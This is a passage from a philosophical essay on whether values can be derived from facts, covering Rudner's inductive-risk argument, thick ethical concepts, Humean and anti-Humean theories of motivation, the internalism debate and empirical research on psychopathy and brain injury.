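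Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues more directly that science involves ethical values. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain. They therefore have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

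Let *p* be the probability that a batch is safe, *a* the loss from releasing a bad batch and *b* the loss from throwing away a good one. Releasing the batch has the lower expected loss if (1 − *p*) × *a* is less than *p* × *b*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). If the loss from releasing a bad batch of buckles is four times the loss from wasting a good one, *p* must exceed 0.8. If the loss from releasing a poisonous drug is 999 times the loss from wasting a safe one, *p* must exceed 0.999. At a probability of 0.95, we should therefore release the buckles and hold back the drug.

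The argument challenges what philosophers call the value-free ideal of science. Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk*, explains that this ideal lets non-scientific values influence which topics scientists study, but not how they assess the evidence. A defender of the ideal can reply, as Richard Jeffrey did, that the scientist's job is only to report the probability of a hypothesis, say 0.95, and that someone else should decide what to do about it. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and answered that to report a probability of 0.95 is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, which again requires deciding whether the evidence is good enough.

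Rudner's reply is stronger for published reports than for beliefs. Whoever signs a report has to decide when to stop checking, but someone can be 95 per cent confident that a drug is safe without first accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence. The calculation also illustrates how people with different goals can share a belief. A manufacturer who doesn't care whether patients die may agree with a conscientious colleague that *p* is 0.95 and release the drug anyway, because for him *a* is small. His indifference may still affect what he knows, since he has little reason to pay for another test. But nothing in Rudner's argument implies that he would learn less than his colleague from the results if he saw them.

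### Thick concepts

Putnam also approached the distinction by examining value concepts. Calling a king "a cruel monarch" criticises him and also describes how he behaves. Following Bernard Williams, philosophers call concepts such as cruel, generous, courageous, rude and selfish "thick", and contrast them with "thin" ones such as good, bad, right and wrong. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internal realism*, Putnam thought that the descriptive and normative sides of thick expressions are inseparable.

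In 1958, Philippa Foot used the word "rude" to argue against Hare. She argued that an act is rude if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect, and that calling it rude condemns it. Anyone who accepts that the act fits this description therefore seems committed to condemning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* compares this with inferring that something is lewd from the fact that it is an overt sexual display. Someone with no objection to sexual display can accept the fact and refuse to condemn it. Foot could reply that this person is only refusing to use a word, like someone who agrees that some fruits are dried plums but won't call them prunes. Whether this reply helps her depends on whether condemnation is part of the word's meaning.

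McDowell imagined an outsider trying to learn such a word from a close-knit community with its own conception of the virtue it names. If the concept consisted of a description plus an attitude, the outsider could learn which acts fit the description, and predict how members would apply the word to new cases, without trying to understand why they admire those acts. McDowell doubted that this is always possible, because the acts may have nothing in common that anyone could recognise without understanding what the community cares about.

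"Cruel" seems to be a good example. Margaret Little pointed out that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, whereas a painful spinal tap is not. It is hard to say what separates the first three from the spinal tap without using the word "cruel" or something very like it.

Hare replied that a hard-bitten person who does not value kindness can still recognise the qualities that others call kind, and can predict that they will apply the word to someone with similar qualities. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, objects that this misses McDowell's point. McDowell explicitly allowed that an outsider need not share the community's admiration, but he doubted that the outsider could predict how the community would use the word without even trying to make sense of that admiration. Hare also assumed that the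 qualities people call kind are purely descriptive, which McDowell denied.

Simon Blackburn, who shares Hare's view that moral judgements express attitudes, gave a better answer. He accepted that some words have no descriptive pattern behind them. There may be nothing that all funny things share except that they amuse us, but this hardly shows that being funny is more than a matter of our reactions. In Blackburn's view, consistency requires us to worry when we react differently to two cases and cannot find a difference between them. He also thought that "cruel", unlike "funny", does have a recognisable descriptive pattern.

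In *From Thick to Thin*, Elstein and Hurka (2009) split thick concepts in a way that allows for McDowell's outsider. One of their analyses, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a courageous act as one in which the agent accepts harm or risk for the sake of goods greater than that harm, and which is good for that reason. The analysis uses only descriptions and the thin concepts of good and evil. But an outsider who ignored the evaluations could not apply it, because he would not know which goals are good enough to justify the risk.

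Pekka Väyrynen thinks instead that words like "cruel" may not be evaluative in meaning. The praise or condemnation comes from how we normally use them in conversation, and we can sometimes set it aside, as when someone says that Isolde is chaste, whether or not that is a good thing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance*, he adds that it may be impossible to say what all pains have in common without using the concept of pain, yet nobody concludes from this that "pain" is an evaluative word. If he is right, Little's examples show that "cruel" is hard to define, but not that its meaning contains a value judgement.

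### Could an indifferent agent learn the word "cruel"?

An agent that understands people well but does not care whether anyone suffers might start with the rule that an act is cruel if it causes pain. But a spinal tap causes pain and is not cruel. The agent could add that the pain must not benefit the person who feels it. But a surgeon who takes bone marrow from a willing donor is not cruel either, although the benefit goes to someone else. The agent would need to learn how much suffering people think a given purpose justifies, and whose feelings they expect one another to notice. Otherwise it could not see why forgetting an invitation might be cruel when forgetting an umbrella is not.

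An agent seems able to understand a value without coming to share it. A skilled bully knows which remark will hurt most because he understands what matters to his victim. Williams likewise thought that an observer must grasp the point of a community's concept in imagination but need not share the community's values. Blomberg complains that neither Williams nor McDowell explains how grasping a value in this way differs from accepting it. The example of the bully suggests a rough answer. Someone who accepts that cruelty is bad has some tendency to avoid or oppose it, whereas the bully only needs to work out how a person with that tendency would react. So even if McDowell is right that we cannot follow the use of "cruel" without understanding the outlook behind it, an agent with quite different goals could still follow how the word is used.

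Cases that people disagree about are harder. Suppose half of a town thinks it cruel to boil lobsters alive and the other half does not. The indifferent agent may be able to predict what every resident will say and still not know who is right. If Väyrynen is right, it could work this out from the non-evaluative meaning of "cruel" and facts about lobsters. On an analysis like Elstein and Hurka's, it would also need to know whether a better dinner is worth the lobster's suffering, if anyone can know that. On Blackburn's view, someone who calls the practice cruel in the ordinary way is partly taking a stand against it, so the agent could describe the dispute but could not sincerely take part. McDowell would say that the agent can settle the question only from within an outlook that gives suffering its proper weight, and it is unclear whether imagining such an outlook would be enough.

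The last two views are the only ones on which the agent's indifference might limit what it can sincerely judge or know about cruelty. Even on those views, the limit would seldom hinder the agent, because for most goals it needs to know only what people will call cruel and what they will do about it.

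## Can a belief motivate action without a desire?

An agent that knows which acts people call cruel can use that knowledge whether it wants to avoid cruelty or to be cruel and escape blame. Hume believed that the knowledge would not move an agent that had no wants. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of Book 2 of the *Treatise*, he argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act and never opposes a passion in directing the will. His word "passion" covers emotions, feelings and desires.

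### Hume on reason and passion

Some reasoning compares ideas, as mathematics does, and some uses experience to discover causes and effects. Hume thinks hardly anyone will claim that mathematics moves people by itself. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt.

Reasoning about causes plays a larger part in action, but Hume thinks it only directs impulses that it does not produce. When we expect pain or pleasure from something, we feel aversion or attraction to it, and the feeling spreads to that thing's causes and effects as we discover them. A man with toothache who learns that oil of cloves relieves pain will want some. If he cared about neither the pain nor the cloves, the discovery would not affect what he did.

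Hume infers that reason can't restrain a passion either. Only an opposite impulse could do that, and if reason could supply one, it could also move us by itself. This is why he calls reason "the slave of the passions". When people describe a struggle between reason and passion, he thinks the struggle is between two passions, one so calm that they mistake it for reason. Kindness to children and the love of life, for example, often cause little disturbance, and we know them more by their effects than by how they feel.

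The toothache case shows that knowing a means is useless without an end, but it leaves open whether a belief could give someone a new end. Hume's theory is also hard to test, because whenever a person acts without feeling any desire, he can attribute the action to a calm passion.

Hume's other argument is that reason cannot contradict a passion, because a passion cannot be false. An idea is true if it agrees with what it represents, but he thinks a passion does not represent anything. He claims that when he is angry he no more refers to another object than when he is thirsty or more than five feet tall. He concludes that a man does not go against reason if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched, or if he would ruin himself completely to spare a stranger some slight discomfort. Hume can still call the first preference monstrous, because he thinks we condemn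 characters through feeling.

Hume's comparison of passions with height is hard to accept, because anger is usually anger at someone, and a longing for a fruit is about the fruit. Hume says that his longing would stop if someone convinced him that the fruit did not taste good, which is easiest to understand if he longed for a good taste. Most of his modern followers accept that desires represent something, and look for a different way to distinguish them from beliefs.

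In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the section of Book 3 that ends with the is-ought paragraph, Hume applied his conclusion to morality. He argued that moral opinions influence what people do, since thinking an act unjust deters them from it and thinking it obligatory moves them to do it, but that reason alone has no such influence. He concluded that the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason.

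This argument depends on what "influence" means. The belief that a building is on fire also influences people, with the help of their desire not to burn. If moral opinions influence people only with the help of a desire to be good, then reason could discover moral truths just as it can discover that a building is on fire. Hume needs the stronger premise that moral opinions move people without the help of a desire. He appeals to common experience, which shows that people often do what they think is their duty, but not whether they also needed a desire to do it.

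### From Hume to the Humeans

The modern Humean theory of motivation is about beliefs, however people acquire them, whereas Hume wrote about reason, which he defined as the discovery of truth or falsehood. The difference matters because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume thought that the belief that pleasure or pain is coming can itself cause desire or aversion.

In *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2008) nevertheless takes Hume to hold that no combination of beliefs can create a desire through reasoning. The two views are compatible if the belief causes the aversion without reasoning, the way learning that someone overheard him can make a man blush.

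Smith's version of the theory leaves open where desires come from. He holds that a motivating reason always consists of a desire for some result and a belief that acting in a certain way would bring it about, and that the agent must put the two together. A woman who wants milk and knows that the corner shop sells it has no motivating reason to go there until she connects the two. Sinhababu thinks that such a belief is not always necessary. Someone who wants to move his hand now does not seem to need the belief that by moving his hand he would move his hand.

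### Smith's argument from goals

The most influential modern argument for the theory comes from Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*. Gibbons (2009), in *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Having a motivating reason involves having a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state with which the world must fit.
3. Being in a state with which the world must fit is desiring.
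4. So having a motivating reason involves having a desire.

Premise 1 is plausible because we usually explain why someone acted by saying what she was trying to achieve. The other two premises rely on the idea of direction of fit, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She imagined a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two pieces of paper may contain the same words. But if "tea" is on the list and the man buys coffee, the mistake is in what he did, assuming nothing was wrong with the list. If he buys coffee and the detective writes "tea", the mistake is in the record. A desire is like the list, and a belief is like the record.

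Gibbons warns against reading too much into this story. A list can be mistaken too, for example if it includes shark-fishing tackle to be bought in Oxford. And if a farmer wants rain and none falls, it makes no sense to say the weather made a mistake.

Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a description of how the two states behave. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he considered what happens when someone who believes or desires that p has a perception that not-p. The belief tends to disappear, while the desire tends to endure and disposes the person to make p true. For example, a man who believes that a door is shut will usually stop believing it when he sees the door open. If he wants the door shut, he will still want that when he sees it open, and may get up to close it.

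### Problems with direction of fit

The awkward phrase "a perception with the content that not-p" keeps Smith from defining belief in terms of belief. Sobel and Copp (2001) point out in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* that anyone who perceives *that* the road is wet believes that it is wet. But a person can distrust a perception with the content that the road is wet.

But a perception that a person distrusts need not affect her beliefs. An experienced driver on a hot day sees what look like puddles ahead and has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance would make him doubt it. By Smith's test, neither state would be a belief. Some desires fail the test too. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, and wants them to win, but she stops caring when she sees them begin to lose. Gibbons adds the example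 of someone who hopes that his team won last night. When he hears that it lost, he doesn't go on hoping or try to change the result.

Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, rejects the defence that a tendency can exist without showing itself, as sugar is soluble even if a lump fails to dissolve in saturated water. He describes drawing two lines of equal length on a board and adding the marks that produce the Müller-Lyer illusion, which makes the lines look unequal. He has measured them, so he still believes they are equal. We have no reason to suppose that this belief has a hidden tendency to disappear.

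A more natural repair is to require that the person accept what she sees. The definition then gives better results, but it is circular, because accepting that the road is wet is believing that it is wet. Sobel and Copp conclude that Smith faces a dilemma. If the new state is a belief, he has used the concept he wanted to explain, and if it is a mere appearance, the person can dismiss it. Saying that she takes the appearance as evidence doesn't help, since that also involves a belief. Allowing any state with the content that not-p doesn't help either, because a desire can also give way to a state with the opposite content. For example, someone who becomes contented with not having seen Paris may lose the desire to see it.

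Some philosophers prefer to define beliefs and desires by what they *ought* to do, for instance by saying that a belief ought to change if it doesn't match the world. Sobel and Copp reply that a state is subject to such a norm because it is a belief, so the norm cannot be what makes it a belief.

Sobel and Copp still suspect that beliefs and desires differ in many ways, including their roles in inference. They also suspect that direction of fit may be no more than a useful metaphor. But Smith's argument needs a notion of fit that makes his premises true and keeps beliefs from counting as states that the world must fit. If such a state is just one that disposes a person to bring something about, then premise 2 is plausible, and so is premise 3 on a broad use of "desire". But a belief about one's duty might then be such a state. If the state must also be insensitive to evidence in a way that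 beliefs are not, then beliefs are excluded, but premise 2 assumes what Smith has to prove. His opponents think that a person can have a goal because of what she believes and would drop the goal if she dropped the belief.

*What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong* (2019) makes a similar complaint about other defences of the theory, which often assume that desires have a special motivating feature that beliefs cannot have. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Pettit replies that Smith neither identifies nor settles the central issue between the two sides. Even if every action involves a desire, Smith's conclusion leaves open whether a belief produced that desire.

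### Desires that come from reasoning

Thomas Nagel thought a belief can motivate action without relying on an earlier desire. Suppose a woman doesn't want milk today but knows she will want some tomorrow morning, when she won't feel like going out, so she buys a carton this evening. Her belief about tomorrow seems to explain the trip and make it reasonable. Nagel could agree that she wanted to go to the shop. He distinguished desires that come over us, such as hunger, from those we reach by deliberating, and thought the second kind need not derive from earlier desires.

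Smith answered that in such a case the person has a normative reason to prepare but not a motivating one. Gibbons finds this puzzling. For Smith, a normative reason is a fact about what would be desirable, which the agent may not know. A man who wants a Picasso has a normative reason to buy the painting in front of him if it is a Picasso, even if he doesn't know it is one and finds it dull. The woman's belief about tomorrow is not a fact of this kind, since it could be false. And if she went to the shop because of that belief, it seems to be a motivating reason.

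A Humean could say instead that she already had a general desire to provide for her future wants. Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays cannot settle the matter, because the two sides will describe it differently. The man knows as well as anyone that he will be in agony on Tuesday, but the knowledge doesn't move him. A Humean can say that he lacks a desire the rest of us have, and Nagel can answer that he is irrational.

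Gibbons defends a different step, from believing that one ought to do something to doing it. If a man concludes that he ought to see a doctor and makes an appointment, he seems to have reasoned well whether or not he also has a desire to do whatever he ought. Similarly, someone who believes that it is Monday and that the library closes on Mondays can conclude that it is closed without a desire to be logical. Gibbons contrasts the doctor case with taking an umbrella because one believes that it is raining. Whether that is reasonable depends on what else is in the person's mind, such as a wish to stay dry.

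The Humean can reply that this second inference only leads from beliefs to another belief, while the patient has to get from a belief to an action. People often agree that they ought to see a doctor and then do nothing. But people also fail to draw obvious conclusions from what they believe, and we don't infer that they lacked a desire to draw them.

Smith's later view is close to Nagel's. In *The Moral Problem* he argued that a belief about what we would desire if we were fully rational can give a rational person that desire. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) objects that reason would then be more than the slave of the passions, since it could raise "an army of new desires" against the old ones. He therefore adds a principle he calls "Desire Out? Desire In!", according to which reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire is among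 its premises. A desire for health and the belief that exercise promotes it can lead to a desire to exercise, but the belief could not do so alone.

### The virtuous person and besires

McDowell's challenge to the Humean theory is more radical. Suppose a kind woman at a party notices that a shy guest is close to tears and goes over to talk to him. McDowell argued in 1978 that a virtuous person's conception of the situation can be enough to explain what she does. We may add that she wanted to help, but we say this because she acted for that reason, not because we have found a separate mental state that moved her. Another guest might notice the tears and feel no inclination to help, but McDowell would deny that this guest sees the situation as she does. He also thought that while a virtuous person sees the situation clearly, the attractions of doing something else give her no reason to act,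 so she does not weigh them against the need to help.

Dancy went further and concluded that a desire is never a motivating reason, as Darwall (2003) reports in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*. For Dancy, the woman's reason would be that the guest is upset.

On one interpretation of McDowell, the woman's conception of the situation is both a belief and a desire, which philosophers call a "besire". Smith thought that a single state with both directions of fit was "just plain incoherent", since on his definition it would have to both disappear and endure in response to the same perception. But Little pointed out that one state could have two contents. The kind woman's state might represent helping as the right thing to do and also aim at her helping. Seeing that she hasn't yet helped doesn't suggest that helping isn't right, so she can keep the belief and still aim to help.

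Law argues that even a state with one content could have both directions of fit. If someone offers you a fortune to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, you have evidence against the belief and a financial reason to hold it. These don't contradict each other because they are different sorts of reason. Similarly, he thinks standards of evidence might apply to a state as a belief while moral or prudential standards apply to it as a desire. This makes besires less mysterious, though it does not show that anyone has them.

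Smith's more persuasive objection is that a person can keep the belief and lose the motive. A severely depressed woman may still think she ought to help her friend but have no inclination to do it. If her judgement and her motive had been a single state, she could not have lost one and kept the other. McDowell could reply that depression has changed how she sees her friend's situation. But if she describes his needs as she did before and still says she ought to help, it is hard to find any evidence of this change except that she no longer acts. David Lewis gave a different, formal argument against identifying desires with beliefs about what is good.

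If depression even occasionally leaves a patient's judgement intact, that is good evidence against besires but much weaker evidence against Nagel. How often it does so is a clinical question. Nagel needs only the claim that a belief can produce a desire in someone who is reasoning properly. Depression might stop a belief from producing a desire, but this doesn't show that the belief would need help from another desire in such a person.

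### Why duty feels different from desire

We often say we are doing what we have to do, not what we want to do. Searle used this contrast against the Humeans, who seem to count both as desires. Sinhababu tries to explain the contrast through the case of a teacher who has promised to return some papers the next day. As he sits down to mark them, friends invite him to a party. The party seems exciting, and missing it would be disappointing, but the thought of breaking his promise fills him with dread.

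Sinhababu explains these feelings by distinguishing positive desires from aversions. We feel delight when we expect to satisfy a positive desire and disappointment when we expect to fail. With an aversion, we feel relief or anxiety. The teacher has a positive desire to go to the party and an aversion to leaving his obligation unfulfilled. Everyone has to admit that aversions exist, because someone who moves away from a swarm of bees feels anxious without consulting any moral principle. Sinhababu therefore thinks the Humean explanation is simpler, since it doesn't need a further kind of motivation that comes from belief alone.

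Another teacher might not consider going to the party at all, rather like McDowell's virtuous person. Sinhababu's explanation is that vivid images intensify desires, and a reliable person doesn't picture himself breaking his promises. He compares this to being offered $100 to jump out of a fourth-floor window. He would refuse out of a calm desire to live, without imagining the fall. If a billionaire instead offered to give $100 million to a medical charity in exchange for the jump, Sinhababu would have to consider it seriously, and his fear would become intense.

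The idea comes from Hume, who discussed a story about ancient Athens. Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greek states. Aristides told the Athenians only that the plan would be greatly to their advantage but terribly unjust, and they unanimously rejected it. A historian had praised their love of justice, but Hume thought "advantage" was too general an idea to excite them. They might have voted differently if they had been able to imagine ruling the sea.

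These explanations make the Humean theory more testable than calm passions alone would. If the teacher has an aversion to breaking promises, he should feel relieved when his students release him from this one, and signs that he might fail should draw his attention. But these effects don't tell us where the aversion came from. An anti-Humean can accept everything Sinhababu says about them and hold that the teacher acquired the aversion by concluding that breaking promises is wrong. To rule this out, we would have to know that an earlier desire was always among the premises of his reasoning, and his feelings on the night of the party are poor evidence for that.

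Sinhababu also claims less than some Humeans, who think it is part of the concept of action that every action needs a desire. He thinks the theory is true of human beings but not necessarily of every possible agent. If he is right, there could be a mind whose beliefs moved it to act without a desire, even though human beliefs never do.

### Internalism, externalism and the amoralist

Smith called the central difficulty about moral motivation "the moral problem". It arises from three claims that are plausible separately:

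- Moral judgements express beliefs.
- Anyone who makes a moral judgement is moved by it, at least somewhat.
- Being moved always requires a desire, and no belief guarantees that a desire is present.

Sinhababu argues that there could be no moral judgements if three claims were all true: moral judgements are beliefs, they move people by themselves, and no belief can do that. Emotivists such as Ayer reject the first claim. Externalists reject the second, which is called internalism. Nagel and McDowell reject the third.

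William Frankena (1958) defined the dispute between internalists and externalists by asking whether someone could see that he has an obligation and have no motivation, actual or dispositional, to fulfil it. Internalists say this is logically impossible, while externalists say it is possible, and that most people are moved by their moral judgements only because they also want to do what is right or care about the people it would help.

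The main example in favour of externalism is the amoralist. He applies the words "right" and "wrong" as competently as anyone, follows moral arguments and can correct other people's mistakes. He agrees that it would be wrong to cheat his business partner, but he doesn't care and cheats his partner anyway, though he isn't depressed, tired or weak-willed. David Brink thought that we can easily imagine such a person, and that internalism is mistaken because it implies he is impossible.

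Hare would answer that the amoralist uses "wrong" only to report what other people think. This may be true of some cynics, but not of someone who disagrees with everyone around him about what is wrong and defends his view with good arguments. Smith compared the amoralist to a person blind from birth who has a reliable way of telling which things are red. Many people would say that she doesn't fully understand colour words, however accurately she uses them. But she clearly lacks the experience of seeing red, whereas the amoralist lacks only the motive, and the two sides disagree about whether a motive is part of understanding "wrong".

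Smith also argued that externalists give a poor account of good people. If an honest voter changes her mind about which party it is right to support, her motivation normally changes too. To explain this, externalists seem to have to assume that she has a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith thought that someone moved by that desire would make a fetish of morality, whereas a good person cares directly about honesty and other people's welfare. Smith's objection is unfair to the voter. If she is unsure which party will help the poor, or how much that matters compared with other things, it is sensible for her to want to find out and do what is right, and this desire need not replace her concern for the poor.

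Smith's considered view was weaker than Frankena's internalism. As Copp (1997) describes it in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, a person who believes that she is morally required to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. This allows for the depressed woman, and for the amoralist if he is irrational. Copp argues that Smith's defence of the requirement fails. An externalist can ask what mistake the amoralist has made, since he has no false belief about his partner and may be very good at getting what he wants. Smith's answer was that the amoralist doesn't desire what he believes he would desire if he were fully rational. But the amoralist may reject that account of what "wrong" means, and then he can think cheating wrong without believing that he would want to be honest if he were fully rational. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, now thinks that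 his book was wrong about what makes desires for things in themselves open to reasoned criticism, and looks for a better answer in the nature of agency.

The amoralist would behave the same way whichever side's definition of a moral judgement we accepted. If internalism is true, he only appears to judge that cheating is wrong, but like the skilled bully he could still understand exactly what harm he does. Hume made a related point against the rationalists, who claimed that the laws of right and wrong bind every rational mind. He wrote, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it," and argued that they would have to prove that knowing those laws necessarily moves every such mind.

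## What does research on people and animals show about belief and motivation?

People with psychopathy seem to be the closest real examples of the amoralist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, they typically reason normally and seem to understand the prevailing moral rules, but often break them without guilt or remorse. Researchers usually identify them with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, in which a clinician uses interviews and records to score twenty items from 0 to 2. The usual threshold is 25 or 30 out of 40.

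If psychopaths judge acts much as other people do but don't care whether they are right or wrong, then some people have moral knowledge without moral motivation. Researchers disagree about whether psychopaths do judge acts this way, and about whether they really don't care.

### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

A 1995 study by the psychologist James Blair suggested that psychopaths do not fully distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. He adapted a test that Elliot Turiel had designed for children. A child hears about a pupil who hits another, or one who wears pyjamas to school, and says whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. By the age of four, most children think that hitting would still be wrong but that the pyjamas would be fine. Blair tested ten psychopathic and ten other offenders, all in prison on charges of murder or manslaughter. The others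 answered much as ordinary adults do, while the psychopaths treated both kinds of act alike.

Psychopaths did not say that hitting is fine once the teacher allows it. This counts against the conclusion, drawn by several philosophers, that psychopaths see hurting people as no different from breaking a rule of etiquette. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) points out that adult psychopaths judged most of the acts forbidden, whereas juveniles with similar traits judged most of them permissible. Adult prisoners who hope for release have an obvious reason to give strict answers.

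Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to reduce this problem with a forced-choice version of the test, which makes it harder to give every act the answer that looks best. Among 109 offenders, total psychopathy scores did not predict how well people told moral from conventional wrongs, though IQ and some narrower components of psychopathy did. This is better evidence than Blair's because the sample was more than five times as large, but the researchers concluded only that there is not enough data to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

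It is also doubtful that the test measures moral understanding. It assumes that moral rules are serious, protect people's welfare and apply regardless of what an authority says. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that rules often have some of these features without the others. Pinching someone hurts but is probably less wrong than blocking a motorway entrance at rush hour, and boxers can waive their right not to be punched. Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker found that ordinary children stopped distinguishing the two kinds of act when both seemed equally serious.

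Cima and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men without convictions in the Netherlands. Some dilemmas involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five, and others involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. The psychopaths also gave similar answers to the others when asked how important it is to keep promises or not to steal. Yet they were the only group whose levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, did not rise significantly in a stress test.

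The paper's title claims more than these results support. The researchers inferred from behaviour and weak emotional responses that the psychopaths didn't care. On four of the eleven dilemmas about harming one person for the sake of others, the psychopaths also accepted the harm 20 to 40 per cent more often than the other groups. With only 14 psychopaths in the study, that difference could be due to chance, but a sample that small could also make a real difference hard to detect.

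The dilemmas also ended with the question "Would you do it?", which is about what a person would choose and need not reveal what he thinks is right. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students whether they would harm one person to save others and whether doing so was acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This is what we would expect if what people want can vary independently of what they know, though the students rated their own traits and the choices were imaginary.

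Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to moral dilemmas and at 0.10 with unusual moral reasoning, so it accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in either. They also counted willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as the unusual answer, but many utilitarians would consider it the right one, so a psychopath who gives it is not necessarily making a moral mistake.

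None of this shows that psychopaths reach their judgements in the usual way. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* discusses brain-imaging studies suggesting that people with high levels of psychopathy rely more on abstract reasoning, while others rely more on emotion. Psychopaths may resemble Smith's blind woman, who can tell which things are red without seeing them.

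People with psychopathic traits who call an act wrong may be reporting other people's standards. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some American online workers whether they personally found various acts acceptable, and asked others whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathic traits are associated with differences in both kinds of judgment. The distinction matters because an amoralist must himself think that cheating is wrong, not just know that other people do.

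### Do psychopaths lack empathy?

A 2025 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and three colleagues found little evidence for the other half of the description, the usually taken-for-granted claim that psychopaths don't care, according to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* They collected 66 studies of empathy in people assessed with the checklist, covering 5,711 participants. About 89 per cent of the 1,672 results in these studies were not statistically significant.

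Counting results this way can be misleading, because small studies often miss real but modest effects. However, the review found a higher proportion of non-significant results in the studies with more statistical power, which we would not expect if small samples were hiding a real deficit. Many of the studies also used questionnaires or asked people to recognise emotions in faces. Someone can recognise fear and not mind causing it, so a normal score on a face test is weak evidence of whether a person cares.

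Other reviews reach a different conclusion. Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, combined 14 studies with 5,328 participants and found that psychopathy was more strongly linked than narcissism or Machiavellianism to low affective empathy, a weak tendency to share other people's feelings. Reviews may disagree because clinical assessments and self-report questionnaires identify different people. Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues (2025) investigated this possibility in *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* because earlier findings on emotional responses were inconsistent.

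Psychopathy is therefore a poor example of a clean separation between knowledge and motivation. The studies of moral judgement make it doubtful that psychopaths lack moral knowledge, but the more their feelings resemble other people's, the less their behaviour shows about moral judgement without concern for others. Larsen discusses the related point that if psychopathy were an emotional deficit that damages moral judgement, psychopaths' judgements should be much stranger than they are.

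### Brain injury and internalism

Brain injuries show the contrast more sharply, because we can compare a person's behaviour before and after. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio described a man with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, near the midline. He had been a successful professional, but after the injury his decisions at work and in his personal life were disastrous. Yet when Saver and Damasio gave him hypothetical social problems and asked what someone could do, what would probably happen next and what would be right, he did as well as healthy people or better.

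In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies argued that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex are "walking counterexamples" to internalism, the view that anyone who makes a moral judgement has some motivation to act on it. These patients seem to make ordinary moral judgements without being moved by them. Part of her evidence was that they don't show the usual change in skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, when they see disturbing pictures. This is weak evidence that they have no motive at all, because people can act on a motive without arousal, as when a driver stops at a red light out of a settled wish to drive safely.

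Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine defended internalism against both kinds of case. They argued that psychopaths "do not mean what the rest of us mean when using moral terms", so their statements are not real moral judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this argument relied on results like Blair's, which now look unreliable. Roskies replied that the studies do not show that psychopaths lack moral concepts. Victor Kumar took a middle position, arguing that psychopaths grasp moral concepts only partly and so make "proto moral judgments".

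It is harder to say that Saver and Damasio's patient did not understand moral words, since he had used them normally for years before his injury. But an internalist could point out that he was answering questions about imaginary people, whereas internalism is about judgements like "I ought to pay this man back now". The tests did not show that he made such judgements when he behaved badly. He also harmed his own interests as much as anyone else's, so he seems less like the amoralist, who is good at getting what he wants, and more like Smith's depressed woman, whose judgement fails to move her because her practical reasoning is impaired.

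His moral judgement may not have been entirely normal either. Cima and colleagues describe research on other patients with damage to the same area. Like healthy people, these patients found impersonal harms more acceptable than personal ones, but they were more willing than healthy people to approve of a personal harm that would save several lives. The injury may therefore affect some judgements as well as the motive to act on them.

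The strictest internalists can say that an unmoved patient, like the amoralist, only appears to make moral judgements. Dung explains in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that their claim is about what counts as a moral judgement and does not predict what such judgements cause, so no experiment could refute it.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

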